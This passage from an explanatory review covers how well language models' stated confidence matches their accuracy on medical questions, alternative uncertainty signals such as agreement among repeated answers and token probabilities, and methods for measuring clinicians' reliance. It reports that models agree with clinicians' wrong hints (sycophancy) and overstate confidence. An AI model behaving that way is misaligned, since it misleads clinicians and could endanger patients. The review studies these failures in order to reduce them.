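If the physician in the headache case types "neurology thinks this is migraine", the chatbot may therefore agree because of the hint, and its confidence may not indicate whether it is right. She could easily mistake that agreement for an independent second opinion. Geduk and colleagues tested only wrong hints, but a correct hint would probably improve the answers, so the harm in practice also depends on how often clinicians' suspicions are correct. Their cases were in Turkish and came from one specialty, they recorded one response to each prompt, and they left the models' optional reasoning modes off. The effects could be smaller or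 larger under other conditions.

### Medical images

On questions about medical images, the accuracy of models' stated confidence depends on the answer format. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, 2026) tested open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters on three sets of such questions, mainly about radiology. For the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, stated confidence had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.243 on closed questions, such as those with a yes-or-no answer, and 0.419 on open-ended ones. Physicians mostly ask open-ended questions, so calibration measured on closed questions may look better than it will be in use.

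Stated confidence from one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better on open questions (AUROC 0.71) than on closed ones (0.60), even though models of this size overstated their confidence more on open questions.

Larger models were not reliably better calibrated. In 15 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, the larger model was better calibrated in 8 and worse in 7. For these comparisons, the researchers measured confidence by how often a model repeated its answer across 20 attempts, not by asking it for a rating. Changing the prompt did not consistently improve calibration either. The most successful variant, which asks for several candidate answers, still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.356 for stated confidence on open questions.

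### Lists of possible diagnoses

Succi's remark that models struggle to keep a broad differential is based on a study by his team. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 published cases in stages, from the list of possible diagnoses to tests, final diagnosis and management. The models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital system where Succi works. But their failure rates on the list of possible diagnoses often exceeded 80%.

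The scoring explains part of that contrast. A model passed a question only if it named every correct option and no incorrect ones, so a list missing one correct option failed just as a useless list did. In a regression on the paper's accuracy measure, models scored about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. That is still a clear weakness, but much smaller than it appears from the failure rates.

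Rao and colleagues did not ask the models for confidence ratings or measure their certainty. They inferred from the incomplete lists that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers."

### Why models overstate their confidence

Three explanations are common, but the medical tests support them only indirectly because the teams tested models that developers had already finished training. To isolate a cause, researchers would have to train versions of the same model differently and compare their confidence ratings.

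One explanation is that developers train chatbots partly on which answers people prefer. If people prefer an assured answer to a hedged one, and cannot tell which is right, the training rewards assurance whether or not the model has grounds for it. Geduk and colleagues note that researchers attribute sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, partly to this kind of training. The models they tested often agreed with wrong hints, but agreement is different from assurance, and the models' stated confidence fell when they received a hint. A better test would compare confidence ratings from the same model before and after preference training. Omar's team did not make this comparison, because it used only the "instruct" versions of open models, which developers have already trained to follow instructions.

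Another explanation is that grading rewards guessing. Most exams give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess among four options then earns 0.25 points on average, and abstaining earns none, so training or selecting models for high scores favours those that always answer. Deducting points for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs *k* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right, its average gain from answering is

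$$p - k(1-p),$$

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a deduction of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

This explanation predicts the low abstention rates in the tests with missing information. Tahermazandarani and colleagues similarly suggest that models learn mainly from tasks that have a right answer and so get little practice in recognising when none exists, but they did not test the idea. Neither account explains why a model states 90% confidence, since it could guess and state 25% without lowering its exam score. GPT-5 partly behaved this way when the right option was missing, usually answering but with lower confidence. Stated confidence does not affect ordinary exam scores, so this scoring encourages neither high nor low numbers. Scoring the confidence ratings as well, for example with the Brier score,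 would penalise confident errors.

The third explanation is that models imitate the human writing from which they learn to generate text, including their ratings. If people mostly write down a percentage when they are fairly sure, numbers such as 90% will be common in that writing, and a model may reproduce them whatever its chance of being right. Several results fit this account. In the general-knowledge tests by Dai and Wang, each model's three most common values made up most of its ratings. In the gastroenterology test, the weakest models gave nearly the same mean rating as the strongest. GPT-4o's confidence was also much lower when Omar's team had it divide 100% among options, which people rarely do in ordinary writing. But a model trained to sound assured would also give a narrow range of high ratings, so these results cannot separate imitation from human preference.

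All three causes could operate together. Kumaran and colleagues found a signal inside models that influenced their later ratings, which suggests that overconfidence has causes besides a lack of information about the answer. Some of it may arise when the model turns the information it has into a number, a step that preference training and imitation could both distort.

### Whether newer models do better

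Within OpenAI's models, the gap between confidence and accuracy has narrowed on exam questions, at first because accuracy improved. In the gastroenterology test, the gap fell from 38 points for GPT-3.5 to 10 for o1-preview, as accuracy rose from 48% to 82% and mean confidence rose from 86% to 92%. Naderi and colleagues suggest that better calibration across models may result from higher accuracy. If stated confidence stays near 90% whatever the difficulty, the gap will reopen on questions that the newer model often gets wrong.

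The change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 looks more substantial. On the unaltered MedMCQA questions, accuracy rose by only 4 points, while mean confidence fell by 10 and the ECE dropped from 0.119 to 0.040. GPT-4o gave about 90 of its 108 wrong answers with high confidence, compared with about 17 of 86 for GPT-5. This suggests that GPT-5's confidence ratings also separated right from wrong answers better, although the paper doesn't report an AUROC. The questions have been public since 2022, so either model may have seen some of them in training.

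| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing exams, 100% divided among options | GPT-4o | 74% | 63% | −11 points |
| Gastroenterology exam, rating from 0 to 10 | GPT-4o | 74% | 89% | 15 points |
| Gastroenterology exam, rating from 0 to 10 | o1-preview | 82% | 92% | 10 points |
| MedMCQA, one rating per answer | GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 13 points |
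| MedMCQA, one rating per answer | GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | −2 points |
| Open-ended oral radiology cases, no hint | Five models from March 2026 | 59% | 90% | 31 points |

GPT-5's improvement may not carry over to clinical use. The five models in the oral radiology test (last row) were the newest in any of these studies, yet they were more overconfident than GPT-4o was on exams. Their confidence ratings differed by only 3.5 points between right and wrong answers, which is within the range Omar's team found for older models. But the comparison is not a fair measure of progress, because the radiology cases were open-ended and evidently harder. The published calibration figures also combine all five models, so ChatGPT-5.3 may have been better calibrated than the average.

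Reasoning modes add another uncertainty, because Geduk and colleagues switched them off and many clinicians will use products that leave them on. Longer reasoning could improve the ratings by improving accuracy, but it might not make models express doubt more often. When Machcha and colleagues enabled the "thinking" mode of Qwen models, accuracy rose slightly and the models abstained slightly less often. To find out whether the gap has narrowed for the questions clinicians ask, researchers would need to give successive versions of a model the same open-ended cases, with reasoning on and off, and report each version's ratings separately.

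## Alternatives to asking the model how confident it is

Because stated confidence hardly differs between a model's right and wrong answers, researchers have tried other signals, including the probabilities the model assigns to the words it generates, agreement among repeated answers, activity inside the model, and assessments from a second model. They have also adjusted stated confidence using cases with known answers and trained models to state it better. Several of these methods separate right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does, but some need access that a hospital buying a finished product will not have.

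### Token probabilities

When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, the probability it computed for that letter can serve as its confidence. This number comes from the same run that produced the answer, so it needs no extra computing, but the vendor has to make it available. Bentegeac and colleagues (2025) had to leave Claude and Gemini out of *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* because the vendors did not provide these probabilities when the models were chosen in May 2024.

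They gave nine other models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. For every model, token probability separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.87 compared with 0.51 to 0.70. GPT-4o, which did best on both measures, got 89 of every 100 answers right. A physician who checked only the answers below the best token-probability cutoff would have checked about 28 of the 100 and caught nearly 10 of the 11 errors. With the best cutoff for stated confidence, she would have checked about 38 and caught 8. Both results somewhat overstate how well the cutoffs would work on new questions, because the team chose them using the same questions it tested them on.

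Showing clinicians the raw probabilities would mislead them. GPT-4o's best cutoff rounds to 100%, so even an answer at 99% counts as doubtful.

Token probabilities are also harder to use when the model writes a diagnosis in its own words. It may divide its probability among "migraine", "migraine without aura" and "acute migraine attack", although all three would lead the physician to the same treatment. Averaging token probabilities over a long answer includes many words unrelated to the diagnosis. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, had ten open models write full answers to medical exam questions, and scores based on token probabilities mostly did poorly on both discrimination and calibration. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that a model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, which inflates the probability of its final answer.

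### Agreement among repeated answers

A tester can instead ask the model the same question several times, in separate sessions, and see how often the answers agree. This requires only the text of the answers and some randomness in how the software picks tokens. The tester groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates the share in the largest group. If the answers are free text, a person or another model has to decide which ones belong together, for example whether "migraine" and "migraine with aura" count as the same answer.

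Suppose the chatbot answers the question about the woman with the sudden headache ten times. It answers migraine seven times, a bleed twice and tension headache once, so the agreement is 70%. This is a rough estimate of how often this model, with this prompt and these settings, will answer "migraine". Seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

The 70% measures how often the model's answers agreed, not the probability that the patient has migraine. Repeating the question adds no facts about her. Answers with 70% agreement might be right 70% of the time, but only a test on cases with known diagnoses can show that. The two answers that named a bleed may be more useful than the 70%, because they point to a dangerous alternative that the physician can investigate.

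Entropy takes account of all the groups, not just the largest. If *p* is the share of answers in each group, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

which is zero when all the answers agree. Answers split 7–2–1 have an entropy of 1.16 bits and answers split 7–3 have 0.88, although agreement is 70% in both cases. Researchers call this semantic entropy when they group the answers by meaning.

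Testoni and Calixto collected ten answers from each model to each of 1,810 exam questions. Semantic entropy performed best among the scores they compared, which included the models' own confidence ratings. They note that an earlier comparison, which used older models and covered only diagnosis and treatment, also found that agreement among answers was the best signal, though it was still imperfectly calibrated.

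The quality of the signal varied among the 11 specialties. In obstetrics and gynecology, the smallest model got only 51% of questions right, but its entropy separated right from wrong answers better than any other model's. In pediatrics, the most accurate model got 89% right but was less well calibrated than one that got 85%. Quality also varied by type of question. A biomedical model was the most accurate on questions about procedures and operations but had the worst calibration and discrimination on them. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since a model that gets 83% of 145 gastroenterology questions right leaves only 25 errors to analyse. Even so, a hospital that plans to use a tool in neurology should test the signal on neurological cases rather than rely on an overall average.

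### Combining agreement with stated confidence

In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (2026), Han, Shin and colleagues tested a hybrid of the two signals on 94 multiple-choice cases. Four commercial models each answered every case 20 times. For each option, they multiplied the share of answers that chose it by the average confidence stated in those answers, and took the highest result. If the seven "migraine" answers had an average confidence of 90%, the hybrid score would be 0.7 × 90 = 63.

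| Model | AUROC of first stated confidence | AUROC of agreement | AUROC of hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Agreement among repeated answers was clearly better than stated confidence only for Gemini 3 Pro. The other differences were small compared with the uncertainty in a sample of 94 cases, and for Claude 4.5 Sonnet a single stated rating did slightly better than agreement among 20 answers.

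The hybrid also improved calibration. For GPT-5, its ECE was 0.098, compared with 0.176 for the first stated rating. But the hybrid multiplies two fractions, and the result can't be higher than either, so it would reduce overconfidence even if combining the signals added no information. The researchers devised the score after collecting the data, so it needs testing on new cases.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly takes time and money. Han and colleagues found that about ten answers per case were enough for stable results. Ten answers took about one minute with GPT-4o and 16 minutes with GPT-5, which reasons at length. Sending the requests simultaneously would shorten the wait but not reduce the cost, which was about ten times that of a single answer.

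### When a model is consistently wrong

Agreement cannot reveal an error that a model makes every time. If the chatbot gives too much weight to the woman's history of migraine and too little to the abrupt onset, it may answer "migraine" ten times out of ten. Agreement is then 100%, the entropy is zero, and the hybrid score equals the model's average stated confidence. The token probability will probably be high too. Repeating the question more times would not help, and increasing the randomness would make the answers vary without improving the model's assessment of the case.

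In the ultrasound test, Gemini 3 Pro's first answer was right in 70 of the 94 cases, and the most common of its 20 answers was right in 68. Han and colleagues suggest that the model often repeated the same wrong answer, so a majority vote could correct little. A misleading hint could have the same effect, because every repetition of the prompt would contain it.

Other signals can also fail to reveal that a model has ignored the image it was asked about. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, compared nine of them on questions about medical images. In one experiment they replaced the images with unrelated photographs, and some of the models' answers did not change, which suggests that the models had not relied on the image. These answers were less accurate than the others, but only one signal was significantly lower for them, by just 1.4 percentage points. That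 signal was the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its answer was true.

### Probes and second models

A probe is a small program that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether the model's answer is right. To build one, researchers run the model on thousands of questions with known answers, record its internal activity, and train the probe to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A probe adds little computation per answer, but it needs access to the model's internal activity, which in practice requires an open model or the vendor's cooperation.

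Probes tend to lose accuracy on subjects they were not trained on. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on trivia. Its AUROC was 0.82 on trivia but 0.55 on medical exam questions. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on questions about everyday photographs and tested them on three sets of medical image questions. The best probe had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.70 and did about as well as token probabilities on two sets and worse on the third.

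Retraining that probe on up to 2,500 medical questions raised its AUROC to between 0.72 and 0.84, but a simple program given only the question text, without the image or the answer, reached 0.69 to 0.79. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning which kinds of question the models usually get right. This is useful for deciding which answers to check, but it provides little information about the particular patient.

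Testoni and Calixto tried a similar method that needs only a model's text. They counted the words and word parts, self-directed questions and uses of "Wait" in the model's written reasoning, and trained a simple formula to predict accuracy from these counts. For the two reasoning models they tested, the formula did nearly as well as semantic entropy, using one answer instead of ten. The method works only if the vendor shows the full reasoning.

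A second model can also read the question and the answer and estimate whether the answer is right. Damani and colleagues trained one on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. Its AUROC was 0.66 on these questions, against 0.50 for the first model's own ratings, but only 0.58 on other kinds of question. None of the questions were medical. A hospital could instead prompt a second commercial model for a rating. In one trial, physicians saw such ratings from three other models. But if the models learned from similar texts, they may make the same mistakes.

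### Recalibration on local cases

Recalibration replaces each rating with the accuracy the hospital has measured for answers with that rating. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the software would show 80% instead of 95%. If there are many different ratings, the hospital can fit a smooth curve through the results. Recalibration works with any numerical signal and needs nothing from the vendor, but the hospital has to collect cases with known answers and set some aside to check the result.

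Recalibration normally leaves discrimination, or how well the ratings separate right from wrong answers, unchanged. Khanmohammadi and colleagues cite earlier image tests by Byun's team, in which standard recalibration reduced calibration error but did not improve discrimination. If recalibration changes confidence ratings of 95% and 60% to 75% and 73%, the original ratings were nearly useless for choosing which answers to check.

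### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Developers can also train the model itself to give better ratings. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which rewards guessing just as exam marking does. Damani and colleagues subtracted a penalty for poor ratings, based on the Brier score:

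$$\text{reward} = y - (c - y)^2$$

Here *y* is the usual score and *c* is the stated confidence. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its average reward is

$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2,$$

which is highest when *c* equals *p*. A model that is right 70% of the time earns 0.49 on average if it states 70%, but only 0.40 if it states 100%. At the best rating the average reward is *p*², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

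Bani-Harouni and colleagues used a logarithmic penalty, which punishes confident errors much more heavily. Adding it to the usual reward could teach a model to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state 0% confidence. That would earn 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated at 50% confidence, would earn −0.19 on average. They avoided this by fixing the answer first and rewarding only the confidence rating.

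In one study, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on trivia and then tested it on medical exam questions. Calibration improved greatly, with ECE falling from 0.448 to 0.115. AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66, which is still poor discrimination, and accuracy stayed at about 51%. Training took seven days on one graphics processor, and the trained model gives its ratings with almost no extra computation. The researchers tested only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how much the training would help larger commercial models.

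Damani and colleagues did not test their method on medical questions, but they found that ordinary reinforcement learning worsened calibration on unfamiliar subjects, raising the average ECE from 0.40 to 0.46. With their reward, it was 0.21. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach to confidence the model states during its reasoning as well as at the end. A hospital can use these methods only on an open model that it trains itself. Otherwise, it can ask whether the vendor used one of them.

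### Choosing a signal when the vendor exposes only text

| Signal | What it needs | Extra computing per answer | AUROC compared with stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities from the vendor | None | 0.87 vs 0.70 (GPT-4o, exam questions) |
| Agreement | Text only | About ten answers | 0.79 vs 0.53 (Gemini 3 Pro), 0.67 vs 0.71 (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) |
| Hybrid | Text only | About ten answers | 0.83 vs 0.53 (Gemini 3 Pro), 0.68 vs 0.71 (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) |
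| Retrained probe | Model internals and labelled cases | Very little | 0.84 vs 0.63 (five open models, radiology questions) |
| Second model, trained | Text and labelled cases | One run of another model | 0.66 vs 0.50 (non-medical questions) |
| Recalibration | Labelled cases | None | Normally no change |
| Calibration training | Ability to train the model | None | 0.66 vs 0.51 (small model, exam questions) |

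The rows come from different models and questions, so they can't be used to rank the methods. If the vendor provides only text, the practical choices are stated confidence, agreement among repeated answers, a hybrid of the two, and a rating from a second model. A hospital should compare them on the same local cases, because the best choice evidently depends on the model. If one stated rating separates right from wrong answers as well as ten repetitions do, the hospital can use the rating and avoid the delay of repeating the question. If agreement is better, the wait may be acceptable for a referral that a specialist will read tomorrow but not for a patient in the emergency department. The hospital should recalibrate whichever signal it chooses before displaying it as a percentage.

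It should also confirm that repeated questions produce independent answers. If the product stores its first answer or runs without randomness, agreement will always be 100%.

### Setting a threshold for withholding an answer

The system can use the signal to withhold answers that score below a threshold or send those cases to a colleague for review. The hospital first has to decide what error rate it can accept among the answers shown. It then collects local cases with known answers, calculates the error rate above each possible threshold, and picks the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate within the limit, with a margin for chance.

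The margin is essential because the measured error rate can be lower than the true one. In the example of 100 answers, those rated 95% had a measured error rate of 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 30%, so a hospital with a limit of 20% should not adopt 95% as its threshold. Strict limits require many cases. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the answers shown are wrong, the hospital would need at least 59 answers above the threshold without a single error. If it tried 100 thresholds and applied a standard correction for having so many chances to succeed, it would need at least 149 error-free answers.

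Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested how well different ways of setting a confidence threshold kept the error rate to 20%. With a fixed threshold of 80% confidence, chosen without local cases, errors exceeded the limit in 12 of the 28 combinations where any answers passed. With a threshold chosen from labelled cases but without a margin, errors exceeded it in 409 of 778 trials. With a margin, they exceeded it in only 1 of 210 trials, where the error rate was 20.3%.

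The drawback is that the system withholds many answers. On radiology questions, thresholds with a margin let through about half the answers from each of the three most accurate models. On pathology questions, no signal trained without medical cases met the 20% limit. No method met a 5% limit on any dataset.

Labelled cases can also improve the signal, but a hospital with few of them may do better to use them all to set the threshold. With 500 labelled radiology questions, the researchers could show 49% of one model's answers when they used all the questions to set the threshold, but only 5% when they used half to retrain the probe.

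These limits count every error equally, so a threshold that meets them could still let through an answer that misses a bleed. The hospital can set a stricter limit for dangerous conditions or send certain cases, such as abrupt headaches, for review regardless of the signal. It also needs to set the threshold again if the model, the patients or the way clinicians phrase their questions changes.

The system can show several possible answers when it is uncertain, instead of withholding its answer. Conformal prediction uses cases with known answers to decide how many options to show so that the right one is included at a chosen rate. Testoni and Calixto aimed for 90%. One model's sets included the right answer 93.8% of the time, with an average of 1.18 options, but another's included it only 85.5% of the time. For the woman with the headache, a set that listed both migraine and a bleed would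 be more useful than no answer, but it could list the bleed only if the model had generated that answer.

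## How to measure whether clinicians' trust matches reliability

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "I trust the AI's predictions". The answers describe a general attitude, which can stay the same while behaviour changes. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people recruited online identify the city in photographs with help from a simulated AI. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Trust in its predictions did not differ significantly between the groups, averaging 5.0 to 5.2 out of 7. But the group that saw 80% switched to the AI's wrong answers at a rate of 41%, compared with 28% in the group that saw 70%, so the questionnaire alone would have missed the harm from inflated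 confidence.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and concluded that trust scores do not show whether people rely on the right advice. For example, people may express high trust in a system because it agrees with them.

### What to record

For each case, investigators need the clinician's answer before she sees the model's advice, the advice with its stated confidence, her final answer, and the correct answer. They should also record what she does next, because advice can change a patient's care without changing the diagnosis. If the physician in the headache case already suspects migraine and the chatbot agrees, her diagnosis stays the same, but she may no longer order the scan.

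The time a physician spends on a decision and the checks she makes help distinguish over-reliance from automation bias. The software can log which references she opened and which tests she requested. Time is harder to interpret, since a quick decision may mean that she recognised the disease. Comparing the time she spends on right and wrong advice is more informative, because it shows whether she slows down when the advice is wrong.

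Using a language model can also slow physicians down. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, describes a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer.

### The four outcomes

Advice can be right or wrong, and a clinician can follow or reject it. Suppose clinicians receive 200 recommendations, of which 160 are right:

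| | Followed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 150 | 10 (under-reliance) | 160 |
| Wrong advice | 28 (over-reliance) | 12 | 40 |
| Total | 178 | 22 | 200 |

The clinicians follow 178 of 200 recommendations, or 89%. That figure says little about whether they choose well, so the investigators calculate a rate for each kind of advice:

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{28}{40} = 70\%, \qquad \text{under-reliance} = \frac{10}{160} \approx 6\%$$

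The clinicians follow 94% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice, so they distinguish the two to some extent. If rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right answer, and rejecting right advice always leads to a wrong one, they are right in 150 + 12 = 162 cases, or 81%, compared with 80% if they had accepted everything. Their 12 helpful rejections and 10 harmful ones give a net gain of two right answers, which could easily be due to chance.

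The first assumption is also generous, because a physician who correctly rejects "migraine" may still choose another wrong diagnosis. If only half of the 12 rejections led to the right answer, final accuracy would be 78%, worse than blind acceptance. A study should report dangerous errors, such as missed bleeds, separately.

### Why the first answer matters

The table of four outcomes does not show whether the advice changed anyone's mind. Suppose the clinicians in the example also answered each case before seeing the advice:

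| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 120 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong, same as the advice | Wrong | Wrong | 20 |

The clinicians' accuracy rose from 70% to 81% because the advice led them to correct 30 wrong answers, while they abandoned only 8 right ones. Of the 28 errors counted as over-reliance, they had already made 20 before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance cannot be inferred when the first answer and the advice agree, and it counts over-reliance only when someone abandons a right answer for wrong advice. By that definition, the clinicians over-relied in 8 of 20 cases, or 40%, not 70%.

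Researchers therefore often analyse only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures how often people switch to the advice in these cases (38 of 60 here) and how often they end up right (42 of 60). Two further measures show whether they switch at the right times:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{30}{30+10} = 75\%, \qquad \text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{12}{12+8} = 60\%$$

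Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance should both be high. The first is the share of wrong initial answers that clinicians correct when the advice is right. The second is the share of right initial answers that they keep when the advice is wrong.

A physician study shows why both measures are necessary. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without a language model, giving 736 pairs of answers. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83% with the model. They adopted right advice about 64% of the time, and when the advice was wrong, they kept their own right answers at about the same rate. When the advice came with a supporting citation, they adopted right advice more often (77%, compared with 34% without one) but kept their own right answers less often when the advice was wrong (35%, compared with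 92%). The citations evidently made them more willing to follow advice in general, without helping them recognise errors.

Published rates also differ in what they include. Li and colleagues report a "disuse" rate of 73% even among people shown well-calibrated confidence. This rate may not indicate severe under-reliance, because it apparently includes every photograph on which participants kept their answer because it already matched the AI's correct one.

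### Plotting reliance

A plot of reliance can show whether clinicians respond to the model's ratings and whether they are right to do so. Suppose the 200 recommendations came with three confidence ratings:

| Stated confidence | Advice that was right | Advice followed | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 102 of 120 (85%) | 118 of 120 (98%) | 101 of 102 | 17 of 18 |
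| 85% | 40 of 50 (80%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 37 of 40 | 8 of 10 |
| 60% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 12 of 18 | 3 of 12 |

The first plot has stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of advice followed on the vertical axis. Its points are (95, 98), (85, 90) and (60, 50), so clinicians do respond to stated confidence. The second plot replaces stated confidence with actual accuracy, which moves the points to (85, 98), (80, 90) and (60, 50). The top group is now well above the diagonal. Clinicians follow nearly all the advice marked "95%", although 15% of it is wrong, and 17 of their 28 over-reliance errors come from this group.

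If reliance rises with stated confidence but accuracy does not, clinicians are responding to a rating that carries no information, and the developer needs to improve or remove it. In the photograph experiment, for example, participants switched to the AI's answer 40%, 57% and 70% of the time as its average stated confidence rose from 60% to 70% to 80%, while its accuracy stayed at 70%. If accuracy rises with stated confidence but reliance stays flat, the rating is informative but clinicians are ignoring it, perhaps because they haven't noticed it or have learned to distrust it elsewhere.

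Plotting the same decisions by type of case can reveal problems that don't show up in the ratings. For example, clinicians might follow the chatbot's advice equally often for typical migraine and abrupt headache, even though the chatbot is wrong more often about abrupt headache.

A clinician can land on the diagonal without good judgment about which advice to follow. If 85% of the advice in a group is right, a clinician who follows only the right advice makes no errors, while one who follows 85% of the advice at random is right about 75% of the time. Both appear at (85, 85). The last two columns of the table show the difference, so right and wrong advice are worth plotting as separate lines.

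Correcting overtrust can lead to undertrust. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants when the AI was overconfident and gave them feedback during practice. These participants switched to the AI's wrong answers less often (32%, down from 41%), but they also used its right answers less, and their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

### Measuring trust in each answer

Investigators can also ask participants, for every case, "How likely is it that this answer is right?" The responses are on the same scale as the model's accuracy, so investigators can calculate expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC for people as they do for models. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues did this with 301 adults in the United States in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024).

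In the first experiment, 122 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, but no confidence rating. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers compared participants' estimates with the models' token probabilities, not with self-reported confidence. For trivia, they used the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true.

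In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations that expressed confidence as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The researchers then selected the responses where this wording matched the model's token probability.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE of token probability | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE of people, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
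| ECE of people, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUROC of token probability | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUROC of people, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUROC of people, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The calibration gap is the difference in calibration between people's estimates and the model's token probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, people's calibration error was about twice the model's, mainly because people overestimated how reliable the answers were. On trivia questions, the gap was small. The discrimination gap is the corresponding difference in how well the two distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and it was large for all three models. The token probabilities contained useful information that the ordinary explanations did not convey.

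The choice of questions probably contributed to people's overconfidence in some cases. The researchers picked questions that covered the range of token probabilities fairly evenly. As a result, GPT-4o mini answered only 63% of them correctly, compared with 85% on a larger sample, so someone who expected the model's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident.

The second experiment, with 179 different participants, also varied the length of the explanations. The longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at recognising errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the longest and 0.57 for the shortest. A long explanation beside a diagnosis of "migraine" might therefore raise a physician's trust without giving her a better reason to trust it. A study should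 therefore show physicians the same text that the finished product will show.

Matching the wording to the token probability narrowed both gaps, but this result is somewhat optimistic. No participant used a system that matched its wording throughout, and Steyvers and colleagues chose the cutoffs for "not sure" and "sure" using the same data. Averaged over all cutoffs, the AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 instead of 0.69, still higher than with ordinary explanations.

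However, more accurate trust did not lead to better decisions. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and 82% of their answers agreed with the model's. Where they disagreed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Matched wording helped participants recognise doubtful answers, but they didn't know enough to correct them.

This is the main reason to be cautious about applying the results to clinicians. A physician who doubts "migraine" can examine the patient or order a scan, so she could benefit more from honest wording than these participants did. Expertise might also keep her from being impressed by length, but the experiments did not test this. Participants who rated their own knowledge highly were no better at judging the model, though self-rated knowledge is a weak substitute for professional training.

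### An experiment with physicians

The experiment at Dokkyo Medical University, *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, measured trust case by case in physicians. Its tool was not a language model but a program that asks patients about their symptoms and lists ten possible diagnoses. The ten physicians' 200 judgments of whether a list contained the final diagnosis divide as follows:

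| | Physician believed the list | Physician doubted the list |
|---|---|---|
| List contained the diagnosis | 87 | 13 |
| List did not contain it | 64 | 36 |

They correctly judged 87% of the lists that contained the diagnosis but only 36% of those that didn't, for an overall score of 61.5%. They believed 76% of all the lists, although only half contained the diagnosis.

The investigators strengthened the design by building the cases from real patients' records, choosing them to reflect that hospital's mix of common, rare and atypical disease, and including enough wrong lists to measure misplaced trust. But physicians saw the list together with the history and never gave a diagnosis without the list, so the study cannot show how often it changed their minds. They also had only three minutes per case, could not examine the patients, and had no information about the program's accuracy.

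The intervention was the question about trust. Only one group had to judge each list, so the control group provided no judgments for comparison. Being asked may also have changed how much physicians trusted the program. At the end, physicians who had judged the lists estimated the program's accuracy at 72.5%, compared with 45% in the control group. With only ten physicians in each group, this difference could be due to chance. The investigators estimated that a follow-up trial would need about 158 participants.

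### Choosing the share of wrong advice

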